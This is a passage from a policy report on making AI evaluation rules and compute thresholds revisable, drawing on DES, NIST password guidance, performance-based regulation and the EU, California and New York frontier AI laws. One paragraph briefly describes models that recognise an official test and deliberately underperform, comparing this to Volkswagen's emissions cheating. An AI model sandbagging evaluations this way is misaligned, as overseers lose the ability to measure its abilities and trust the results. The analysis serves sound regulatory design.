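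The search for a successor was already under way before the public attacks, so they can't have started it. Experts also learned little from them that Wiener's design hadn't shown five years earlier. But after 1998 the danger was plainly no longer theoretical, and NIST cited an attack as its reason for withdrawing support. NIST could do so because Triple DES was available. Without it, NIST would have had to choose between a weak standard and none, as it did in 1987.

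Critics of an AI evaluation could stage a similar demonstration by finding a model that passes the required test and then shows the dangerous ability under a better one. Publishing it would be harder, because a convincing demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon might itself be dangerous. The foundation harmed nobody by breaking a message written for a contest. Evaluators could show their result to the AI Office in private or use a harmless task of similar difficulty, but either would probably persuade fewer people.

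### Passwords

In June 2004 NIST published guidance for federal agencies on checking people's identity online. A manager named Bill Burr wrote its appendix on passwords. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr looked for data on real passwords, found none and was under pressure to finish. The appendix therefore relied on experiments that Claude Shannon had published in 1951, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text.

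The appendix measured a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character was worth 4 bits and each of the next seven was worth 2. A rule requiring capitals and symbols added 6 bits, and a check against a dictionary of common passwords added up to 6 more. An eight-character password under both rules therefore scored

4 + (7 × 2) + 6 + 6 = 30 bits

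The appendix warned readers to treat these numbers as a very rough rule of thumb. It also predicted that people would satisfy the rule in the simplest way, with a capital letter at the start and a symbol at the end. System administrators adopted the rule but mostly ignored the warning.

The appendix never contained the advice to change passwords every 90 days, although many writers trace that advice to it, including Reilly (2017) in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*. Its examples use password lifetimes of two years and ten years, and only to limit the number of guesses an attacker gets. At the stricter of its two levels for passwords, the chance of a successful guess over a password's whole life could not exceed 1 in 2^14, so a 30-bit password could withstand 2^16, or 65,536, wrong guesses. If a system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses, an attacker gets 2,190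 guesses a year, so by NIST's arithmetic the password could stay in use for almost 30 years.

Evidence against both habits accumulated over the next decade. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) reviews much of it. In a 2010 study, researchers who knew people's old passwords could work out 41% of the new ones with unlimited guesses, because people make small, predictable changes. A 2011 study found that requiring a mix of characters produced weaker passwords than simply requiring longer ones. According to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, some evidence against the habits already existed in 2003, and British officials issued guidance along the new lines in 2015, two years before NIST did.

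In its next major revision, NIST (2017) advised that systems should not require regular password changes or particular mixtures of characters. Burr, by then retired, told The Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." The latest version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), changed "should not" to "shall not" and requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only safeguard. That revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST. It keeps two ideas from 2004, the limit on wrong guesses and the check against common passwords. Both deal directly with how attackers guess, whereas the rule about capitals and symbols depended on an untested assumption about how people choose passwords.

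### The copies of the password rules

NIST could revise its own guidance, but not the rules that other organisations had based on it. For *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, Alroomi and Li (2023) used software in December 2021 to try to open accounts on websites with carefully chosen passwords, and inferred each site's rules from the ones it accepted. Of about 20,000 sites, only a quarter required at least eight characters, as most modern guidelines recommend, and about 12% checked passwords against a list of banned ones. Most sites' policies were closer to older guidelines, though some probably came from default settings in web software rather than from NIST.

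Apthorpe and colleagues examined the published password policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges, which they last checked in May 2025. They found that 27% required everyone to change passwords regularly and 46% required everyone to mix character types. Effort is a poor explanation for keeping regular changes, because dropping them saves time for users and support staff. Ignorance doesn't fully explain it either, because one college introduced regular changes, at an interval longer than 90 days, while telling its users that they were no longer best practice.

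Old rules are harder to drop when an auditor checks for them. Companies that handle payment cards must meet an industry standard called PCI DSS. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, a company that relies on passwords alone must either change them at least every 90 days or continuously analyse the security of its accounts. A company that also uses a second factor, such as a code from a phone, is exempt, but its assessor still has to record why the rule doesn't apply. The Council says a version of the rule for customers of service providers replaced an older requirement only on 31 March 2025, nearly eight years after NIST's reversal.

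The card standard also still requires passwords to contain both letters and numbers. According to WithPCI, a website with an unofficial copy of the text, a company can instead use its own method if it meets the standard's stated objective. A federal agency that takes card payments and protects accounts with passwords alone would break NIST's 2025 rule if it followed the 90-day option. It can satisfy both bodies by adding a second factor or analysing its accounts.

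The Code's wording can spread in the same way, through METR's template and the frameworks that companies publish to satisfy California. If the AI Office replaced an evaluation requirement, these documents would keep the old one until their owners changed them. Reviewers should keep a list of the documents that repeat each important clause and note who can amend them. They can also ask the owners to refer to whichever version of the Code is in force instead of copying its text, although a company might reasonably refuse to bind itself to wording it hasn't seen.

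### What made revision possible

| | Recombinant DNA | DES | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could amend the rule | NIH's director, advised by a standing committee | The Secretary of Commerce, advised by NIST | NIST |
| Time to first major change | 30 months | 22 years | 13 years |
| Evidence for the change | Tests on volunteers, expert meetings and, by 1980, tests on mice | Public searches that found keys, the fastest in under a day | Studies of how people choose and change passwords |
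| Cost to users | Savings for laboratories | New equipment and slower encryption | Some reconfiguration, then savings |
| Replacement | Lower containment levels already in the guidelines | Triple DES, then the Advanced Encryption Standard | Longer passwords, lists of banned passwords and second factors |
| Direction | Looser | Stricter | Fewer rules for users, but longer passwords |

In all three cases, one official or agency could change the text without the signatures of the people who had to follow it. That power isn't enough by itself, because OSHA had it and still lost in court. NIH's guidelines bound institutions that accepted its money, and NIST wrote for federal agencies, so neither had to justify each change separately, as OSHA did for each substance. The AI Office has similar freedom with its guidance, but not with the Code's text.

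All three also had a replacement ready. The best evidence that this matters is DES, which the government kept in 1987, when banks had no substitute, and restricted in 1999, when they had one. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the danger had also become much more obvious by 1999. If a reviewer suspects that a required evaluation is failing, paying someone to develop and test an alternative may still do more good than scheduling another review.

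Biologists and password users both stood to gain from revision, but biologists waited 30 months and password users waited 13 years, so the potential gain alone doesn't explain how quickly a rule changes. The biologists were few and well organised, and they knew exactly which experiments the rules were delaying. Few password users knew where the rule requiring a new password every 90 days came from or whom to ask to change it. Companies that have signed the Code are like the biologists when they want a clause relaxed, but the AI Office can't rely on the people a stricter evaluation would protect to ask for one, because they are more like the password users.

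These cases can't show how much each feature contributed. They were chosen because the rules changed, while the workplace, reactor and arsenic rules in the previous section were chosen because they lasted. The six cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. Only DES became unambiguously stricter, and most outdated AI evaluations will need that kind of revision. NIST's other federal standards would make a better sample, because many of them had five-year review clauses like DES's. A researcher could list every review and compare how often NIST replaced a weak standard when a successor was ready with how often it did so when none was.

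## Set compute thresholds that can be updated

Several laws on frontier AI apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The American threshold, 10^26 operations, began as a temporary default in a presidential order. The order is no longer in force, but the laws of California and New York now use the same figure.

### How a temporary number became permanent

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update the technical conditions under which developers had to report on their models (White House, *EO 14110*). "Until such technical conditions are defined", developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report those capable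 of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rescission also ended the Secretary's duty to replace these interim thresholds.

By then California legislators had borrowed the number for a bill called SB 1047. The March 2024 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models with similar scores on common benchmarks. Its definition of a computing cluster also repeated the order's 10^20 operations per second and its phrase "transitively connected by data center networking". The drafters may have meant the bill partly as a backup to the order, since the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued on a California State Senate page that the order's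 future was in doubt. Amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In the July 2025 draft of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the 10^26 threshold applied only until the Attorney General adopted a new definition, which was due by 1 January 2027, according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025). The Attorney General was to favour definitions that were simple, that developers could apply before training and that outsiders could verify. By September, legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition in order to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's second analysis. Under the final text, California's Department of Technology consults companies, academics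 and others, and recommends each year whether to change the definitions. It may suggest replacing computation with another measure, such as a model's capabilities, but only the Legislature can make the change.

New York's first version of the RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of $100 million in computing costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul then opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. The final version, published by the New York State Senate, again defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California officials' first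 recommendations are due by that January date, so New York's law could take effect with a threshold they have just advised replacing.

| Text | Threshold | Who could change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, later combined with $100 million in training costs | A state body, from 2027 | Vetoed |
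| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 10^26 | Attorney General | Amended |
| SB 53, final text | 10^26 | The Legislature, on yearly advice | Law since September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, final text | 10^26 | Presumably the state legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The order and both earlier Californian texts set a compute threshold and let an official replace it, but the texts that became law kept the threshold without giving an official that power.

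### The reasons legislators gave

The committee's July analysis explains 10^26 mainly by comparison, noting that it is ten times the EU's figure and matches one of the thresholds in SB 1047. Both of the committee's analyses also describe it as operations *per second*, although the bill counts total operations. A cluster running at the order's reporting limit of 10^20 operations per second would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26. The mistake had no legal effect, but it suggests that the analysts adopted the number without recalculating it.

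Supporters gave reasons for a high threshold, but those reasons would support 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 about as well as 10^26, and nobody argued that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, said the definition was meant to reach "a very narrow group of developers", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Wiener said SB 53 was aimed at companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. New York had a further reason, since a shared threshold saves companies from applying two tests. A shared threshold is also harder to change, because a state that changes its threshold alone gives up that benefit.

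The states left out the order's lower threshold for biological models. SB 53 covers only models designed for general use and trained with more than 10^26 operations. A year before he signed it, Newsom had warned in his veto message on SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones.

### The European threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings it under the systemic-risk duties. The provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria that include benchmark results, the size of the training data and whether a model has 10,000 registered business users.

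The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that Article 51(3) gives the Commission this power but no formula for using it. The threshold was still 10^25 in April 2026, when Ansari criticised it as static. Anyone who applies it should check the latest consolidated text of the Act, because a delegated act could change the threshold without much public attention.

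In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover far too many models. It covered a handful when the Act passed, but estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. The chairs had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers. If the threshold covered 200 models, each of the AI Office's 38 safety staff would have about five to follow.

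The chairs suggested four remedies. The Commission could raise the compute threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The last is the quickest, but it would leave providers of models behind the frontier with legal duties that the Commission had only promised not to enforce.

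### What a threshold measures

Training computation is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. Engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations and be covered. A developer can do this calculation before it starts training.

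The total leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this undermines thresholds based on scale, because developers increasingly improve results by letting models reason for longer. If the AI Office counts all training, the total includes the extra training that teaches a model to reason. But a customer may get much better answers by letting the model think ten times as long, and this adds nothing to the total compared with the threshold.

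Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and the small one took 4 × 10^24. If the developer counts only the second run, the small model falls below the EU threshold, although it inherits much of the large model's ability. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting both runs but excluding work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers aren't penalised for steps such as filtering their data. The RAISE Act counts the original training run and any later training, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Reviewers should therefore review the counting rules as well as the threshold, because a narrow count can exempt a model as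 effectively as a higher threshold.

### Whether the number should rise or fall

Drafters need to know what the threshold is for before they can choose a rule for updating it. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise as developers use more compute. The EU defines systemic risk in these relative terms, referring to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

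A threshold meant to identify models that could cause a given amount of harm may have to fall over time. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The committee acknowledged in its September analysis that developers may need less computation to build a dangerous model as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, well below California's threshold.

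A single compute threshold cannot cover both frontier models and smaller dangerous ones for long. A law could use a rising threshold for frontier models and let officials designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous, as the European Commission already can.

### Six ways to set the scope

| Rule | Can a developer apply it before training? | How it keeps up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
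| Fixed number | Yes | It doesn't | Grows out of date |
| Indexed number | Yes | A formula changes it | Errors in the growth rate accumulate |
| Top-*n* rule, such as the 15 largest models | No | Automatically | Depends on competitors' confidential figures |
| Capability test | No | Officials renew the test | Every borderline model needs testing |
| Spending or revenue test | Usually | Partly, as computing gets cheaper | Misses cheap models or new companies |
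| Delegated power to update | Yes, between changes | An official decides | The official may delay or give in to pressure |

A top-*n* rule would match the chairs' assumption most closely, but a company could gain or lose duties because of something a competitor did. It would also exempt the sixteenth-largest model, however dangerous it was.

The federal government has moved to a capability test. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directed agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. This measures one danger directly, and secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test. But a developer can't predict whether its model will be covered, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a narrow definition could leave gaps. The order's review is voluntary. If a binding law used a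 capability test, somebody would have to evaluate a model to find out whether its developer had a duty to evaluate it.

Money is easier to audit than compute. SB 53 reserves its stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts small companies but also a well-funded new one that has sold little. Spending on training is more closely related to the risk than revenue is. A fixed budget buys more computation each year, so a spending threshold partly updates itself. Casper and colleagues recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would trigger the duties, because a developer can lower one by raising the other. For example, data written by people costs a lot but uses no computation. SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both thresholds, which made the law easier to avoid.

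### An example of indexing

An indexed threshold grows at the same rate as the computation used for frontier models. If it starts at *T*₀ and frontier computation doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*T* = *T*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months, based on growth over 13 years. At that rate, computation grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the difference between the European and American thresholds equals less than two years of growth. The table starts from the EU's threshold of 10^25 in June 2024, when the Act was adopted, and also shows a slower rate.

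| Date | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| December 2026 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| June 2029 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

At the faster rate, the threshold for December 2026 would be 32 times the original. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU figure to 10^26 and review it periodically. The indexed threshold would have passed 10^26 in about February 2026, so a single increase to that level would already be out of date.

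The columns also show why writing a growth rate into law is risky. If legislators assumed a doubling time of six months and the true figure was nine, the threshold would be ten times too high after five years, and some frontier models could fall below it. Caputo's argument suggests this could happen, since developers that find other ways to improve their models may increase training computation more slowly. A safer formula would use the growth observed in the previous year, or set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run. Both depend on honest reporting, and Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

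### The case for a plain number

A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute. A developer knows months in advance whether its next model will be covered, and officials don't have to defend a growth rate or a choice of benchmark. Caputo, who is critical of compute thresholds, expects the EU's threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a small office a definite cutoff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary.

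For the largest models, an old compute threshold also errs in the safer direction. As training runs grow, it covers too many models, whereas an old evaluation tends to miss what new models can do. The extra coverage burdens providers well behind the frontier and spreads officials' attention too thinly. Broad coverage of the largest models is a good reason to tolerate a threshold that is a year or two out of date, but a weak reason to keep it indefinitely, especially as smaller models below it become more capable.

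Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. The most practical arrangement is probably a plain number that a named official resets using a published formula. The official would give a year's notice and could depart from the formula for stated reasons. The EU could do this under Article 51(3) without amending the Act's procedure, and it can already designate dangerous models below the threshold. California would first have to give an official the power that its legislators removed from SB 53.

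## Write evaluation requirements that admit better methods

A compute threshold determines which developers must evaluate their models. Whether they can easily switch to a better evaluation later depends largely on how drafters word the duty. Drafters can name a test, list the properties a test must have, name the outcome a developer must show, or require the state of the art. The table applies each approach to the same duty, finding out whether a model would give real help with a cyberattack.

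| Approach | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Named test | Before release, the provider shall run CyberGym on the model and report the share of tasks it completes. |
| Required properties | Before release, the provider shall test whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, with the tools an attacker would have. The tasks must include some that experts have completed and the provider's previous model could not. Another team must be able to repeat the test and get a consistent result. |
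| Outcome | The provider shall release the model only if it does not materially increase attackers' ability to disrupt critical infrastructure. |
| State of the art | Before release, the provider shall evaluate the model's usefulness to attackers with methods that are at least state of the art. |

CyberGym is a benchmark in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in open-source code and tries to exploit them. An inspector can check compliance with the first draft by reading the logs, confirming the test version and perhaps rerunning the test. This takes little expertise, and some developers would rather be told exactly what to do. But the inspector has to pass a developer that ran the test correctly, even if every new model now completes nearly all the tasks.

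To check the properties, the inspector has to read a sample of tasks, confirm that experts have completed some of them, compare the model's tools with those attackers use, and have another team repeat part of the test. This might take weeks and requires someone who knows cybersecurity. In return, the developer can replace the test without asking anyone to amend the code.

Drafters can choose from two recent lists of properties. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (it holds outside that setting), reproducibility, and portability (other organisations can easily run the test on their own systems). The Code's Appendix 3 requires all of these except portability. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk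 evaluations*, ask whether an evaluation is realistic, sensitive, specific to the risk and rigorous. Sensitivity, the ability to register meaningful changes in performance, is the most useful addition for an interim code. With this requirement, a test stops qualifying once nearly every model passes it, and nobody has to amend the code to remove it.

The outcome draft states what the public cares about, but an inspector can't observe attacks that haven't happened yet. The developer has to predict them, and the inspector has to judge the prediction method, which the draft doesn't mention. Under the state-of-the-art draft, the inspector needs to know which methods were most advanced when the developer ran its evaluation.

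Real rules usually mix these approaches. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) describes a spectrum from prescribed designs to pure results, and uses a rule about plants beside railway tracks to show how much the wording matters. A regulator can require that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. The three-foot distance is easy to check, but it may not prevent a fire in a dry summer.

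### Outcomes that nobody could verify

Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the method to the company. The standard example is a limit on factory emissions, which works best when a monitor in the chimney can measure them continuously. At a 2002 workshop summarised by Coglianese and colleagues, American regulators and researchers worried about rare disasters that companies can only predict. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its own models and data so that its preferred approach appears to work. A regulator can respond by approving the prediction method, as regulators did for reactor cooling, but this brings back many of the drawbacks of prescribing methods.

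The evidence on performance standards consists mostly of individual cases. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and his colleagues searched for a systematic study comparing them with other kinds of regulation and found none. More than a decade later, Coglianese still called their supposed superiority "largely theoretical, even conjectural" in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017).

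One of his cases is Volkswagen, which evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Software in its diesel cars recognised the official test and reduced emissions during it. The limit was precise and the laboratory equipment worked, but the results didn't show what the cars emitted on the road. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, except that the developer, unlike Volkswagen, may not know it is happening.

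Coglianese also describes rules that achieved their stated result but created other problems. American regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and some air bags that passed put children and smaller adults at risk. Early child-resistant medicine bottles were so hard to open that many adults left the caps off. A developer that only has to show that its model doesn't help attackers could make it refuse all security work, including work that helps defenders fix flaws. To avoid this, drafters have to address defenders' needs in the requirement too.

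The most expensive example comes from New Zealand, where a performance-based building code took effect on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, builders could use "alternative solutions" if comparisons with approved documents, tests and expert advice showed that the solutions met the code. Private certifiers could also compete with local councils to approve buildings. From the mid-1990s, many builders put up Mediterranean-style houses with no eaves and often no drainage gap behind the cladding. Rain got trapped inside and rotted the timber frames, which from 1995 were often untreated.

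PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem, with a consensus forecast of 42,000, and that repairing those 42,000 would cost NZ$11.3 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, write that many see the affair as a model of how not to introduce this kind of regulation. Layton points out that the repair bill isn't the net cost of the reform. The bill is about NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and less after discounting. A full calculation would also count the reform's benefits, and he thinks it is not inconceivable that they exceed the costs.

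The failure came partly from confusion over who was responsible. A government review in 2009 found that many designers thought builders had to make sure a house met the code, while builders thought this was up to the authority that approved it. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes the problem to weak feedback from local authorities and unclear accountability for finding and analysing failures. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found gaps in accountability in results-based rules for building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear plants, and warned that they can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture.

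*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the regime that replaced New Zealand's first one in 2004 as more conservative but still performance-based. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) likewise doesn't want regulators to abandon performance standards, but does want them to look closely at how they would enforce each alternative. For the cyberattack requirement, this suggests stating the outcome as the purpose, adding properties an inspector can check, and naming who has to investigate when a model that passed turns out to be dangerous.

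### What "state of the art" means in law

Lawyers have used state-of-the-art clauses for decades in fields where technology changes faster than statutes. The best-known analysis comes from a dispute over a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in West Germany. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A farmer living within a mile of the site challenged the licence, and a lower court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act and compared three formulas that legislators can use. Each formula has a rough counterpart in the Code.

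| German formula | What officials have to find out | Nearest term in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practising engineers accept | Best practice, which is what providers accept |
| State of the art | Which methods are the most advanced, even if few people use them | State of the art |
| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | What current science says is necessary | "More innovative" methods, which the Code allows but doesn't require |

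The judges saw a trade-off between keeping a rule up to date with technology and making it easy to apply. Officials can fairly easily find out what most engineers accept, but accepted practice lags behind new technology. A state-of-the-art clause reduces the lag but makes the facts harder to establish. The scientific formula is the most demanding. The full German judgment requires officials to refuse a licence if a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers can't yet build it. An equivalent AI rule would forbid the release of a model if nobody could adequately measure one of its serious risks. Under the Code, companies must instead allow for such uncertainty with a safety margin.

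The court also held that fixing rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety", because they would hold back better precautions. It concluded that people must tolerate some legal uncertainty. The court left officials and, in disputes, judges to decide what an open term requires. For the Code, that decision falls first to the AI Office's small safety team.

### The circularity objection

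Critics of a state-of-the-art clause can object that it is circular. If a few companies define the state of the art by what they do, their first practice becomes the standard for judging that same practice. Suppose ten companies all let a model work for two hours on each cyber task. An official who reads their reports to determine the state of the art will conclude that it is two hours, even if models can do far more in two days.

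The Code's definitions avoid this on paper, because only best practice depends on what the providers accept. A bigger problem is that officials will get much of what they know about advanced evaluation from the companies, which can test their most capable models before anyone else and can pay for long runs. Agreement among the companies is also weak evidence that a method works. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and warns that emerging safety practices may undermine established methods of risk management.

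Drafters can answer part of the objection by adding one sentence stating that a method may be state of the art even if no signatory uses it. They can also require a company to name the strongest outside method it considered and explain why it chose another. The Code already calls for companies to keep a justification for their choice of method, so this requirement would add little work.

Measure 7.6 of the Code already requires a company to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such grounds include a development that materially improves evaluation methods. If a university group published a better test, companies could therefore have to reassess models they have already released.

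An independent body could go further by declaring methods current or retired. Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce of independent researchers that would publish updated evaluation standards, for instance every 12 months or after a qualified alert, vet outside evaluators and audit evaluation results. They suggest placing it in the AI Act's Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or its Advisory Forum, which can include people from companies. The circularity objection is a reason to choose the Panel and to let companies give evidence but not vote. Independent researchers can have conflicts of interest too, so nobody should vote on a test they designed.

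Such a body should probably start by retiring methods. Showing that a test misses abilities that matter is easier than comparing all the candidates to name the best one. Paskov and colleagues warn that their taskforce might struggle to match industry salaries, move too slowly, burden new evaluators or create a false sense of security. A short list of tests that no longer count would reduce most of these problems, though companies might wrongly assume that any unlisted test is sound.

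### Equivalence routes and the burden of proof

Recital 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* suggests a way to accept equivalent methods. If providers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, others should recognise these means as advancing the state of the art and consider adopting them more widely. But the recital doesn't specify who decides, how soon, or what counts as a demonstration. It also covers only more efficient methods, so a more expensive test that finds more dangers would have to qualify under the ordinary state-of-the-art requirement.

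The Code's security rules offer a more usable model. Appendix 4 pairs each objective with a default measure. For example, the default for preventing unauthorised access to stored model parameters is to encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated chip. Under Measure 6.2, a company may use an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the alternative in its report to the AI Office. Drafters could write evaluation requirements in the same form. The objective would be to detect a particular ability, and the default would be a current test for it.

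Equivalence is harder to show for a test than for a lock. Suppose experts have established, through months of expensive work, that certain models can carry out 50 particular attacks. The current test detects 40 of these abilities and a cheaper new test detects 42. The new test finds five that the current one misses, and misses three that the current one finds. If *n* is the number of abilities, *b* the number that only the new test detects and *c* the number that only the current test detects, the difference in detection rates and its standard error are

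*d* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

A developer can claim, with the usual 5% risk of error, that the new test is no more than *m* worse if

*d* − 1.645 × SE > −*m*

Here *d* is 4 percentage points and the standard error is about 5.6 points, so the left side is about −5.3 points. If the AI Office tolerates a loss of up to 5 points, the developer has narrowly failed to show equivalence, even though the new test detected more. If the Office instead had to prove that the new test was worse, it would also fail, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

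The developer should usually bear the burden of proof, since it has the models and the data and gains from a cheaper test. But a good method must be able to meet that burden. With 100 abilities and the same proportions, the left side would be about −2.5 points and the new test would pass. The AI Office could help by keeping a shared set of known abilities for such comparisons and publishing *m* in advance. It could also ask for less proof when a developer adds a test without dropping the old one, since this removes no protection. Once someone shows that the default test misses serious abilities, a developer should have to justify continuing to use it.

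### Proportionate evaluation

EU law limits how much the AI Office can demand. The principle of proportionality requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *Science*, Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office and write in a personal capacity, apply this principle to model evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit, a judgment that depends partly on how dangerous the model seems and how large the provider is.

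This principle can help dislodge an outdated evaluation, because the AI Office would struggle to insist on it once a cheaper one worked equally well. But the necessity test gives nobody a reason to adopt a better evaluation that costs more. To justify requiring one, Mougan and colleagues rely on balancing, and argue that the precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk. They also acknowledge that researchers haven't yet agreed how to decide when two evaluations are "equally effective".

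They suggest testing in stages, starting with cheap methods and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. In their cyber example, a developer begins with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If the model succeeds, the developer moves on to BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts, or to CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most.

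Staged testing saves money but can miss more of the dangerous models. If the first stage catches 90% of them and the second catches 90% of those that reach it, together they catch only 81%. The first stage therefore has to be easier for the model than a real attack, and evaluators have to draw out the model's abilities properly even there. A code could also require developers to send a random sample of the models that the first stage doesn't flag to the second stage, to estimate how many dangerous models the first stage misses.

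Mougan and colleagues offer the three benchmarks only as an illustration. A developer may still find it safest to use exactly those three, because officials from the AI Office have described them in print.

### Keep the methods in an annex

Evaluation methods will change, so drafters can put them in an annex that can be amended without changing the duty in the main text. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for the requirement that high-risk AI systems be robust, meaning that they keep working when their inputs vary. General standards would define the shared principles, and more specific ones would cover particular uses. A regularly updated repository would hold practices and benchmarks, and providers could propose new methods for it.

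The Code's existing appendices don't work this way, because they are part of the text that companies sign. For each method, a separate annex could state the ability it measures, the minimum setup, the evidence for it and its known blind spots. The main text should refer to the annex as amended, since a reference to one edition would repeat OSHA's mistake of turning a 1968 list into law. The annex should list several methods for each risk where they exist. Coglianese and colleagues note that even non-binding codes of practice sometimes work like the prescriptive rules they were meant to replace, and listing only one method would make that more likely.

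A cyber requirement that combines these elements might read:

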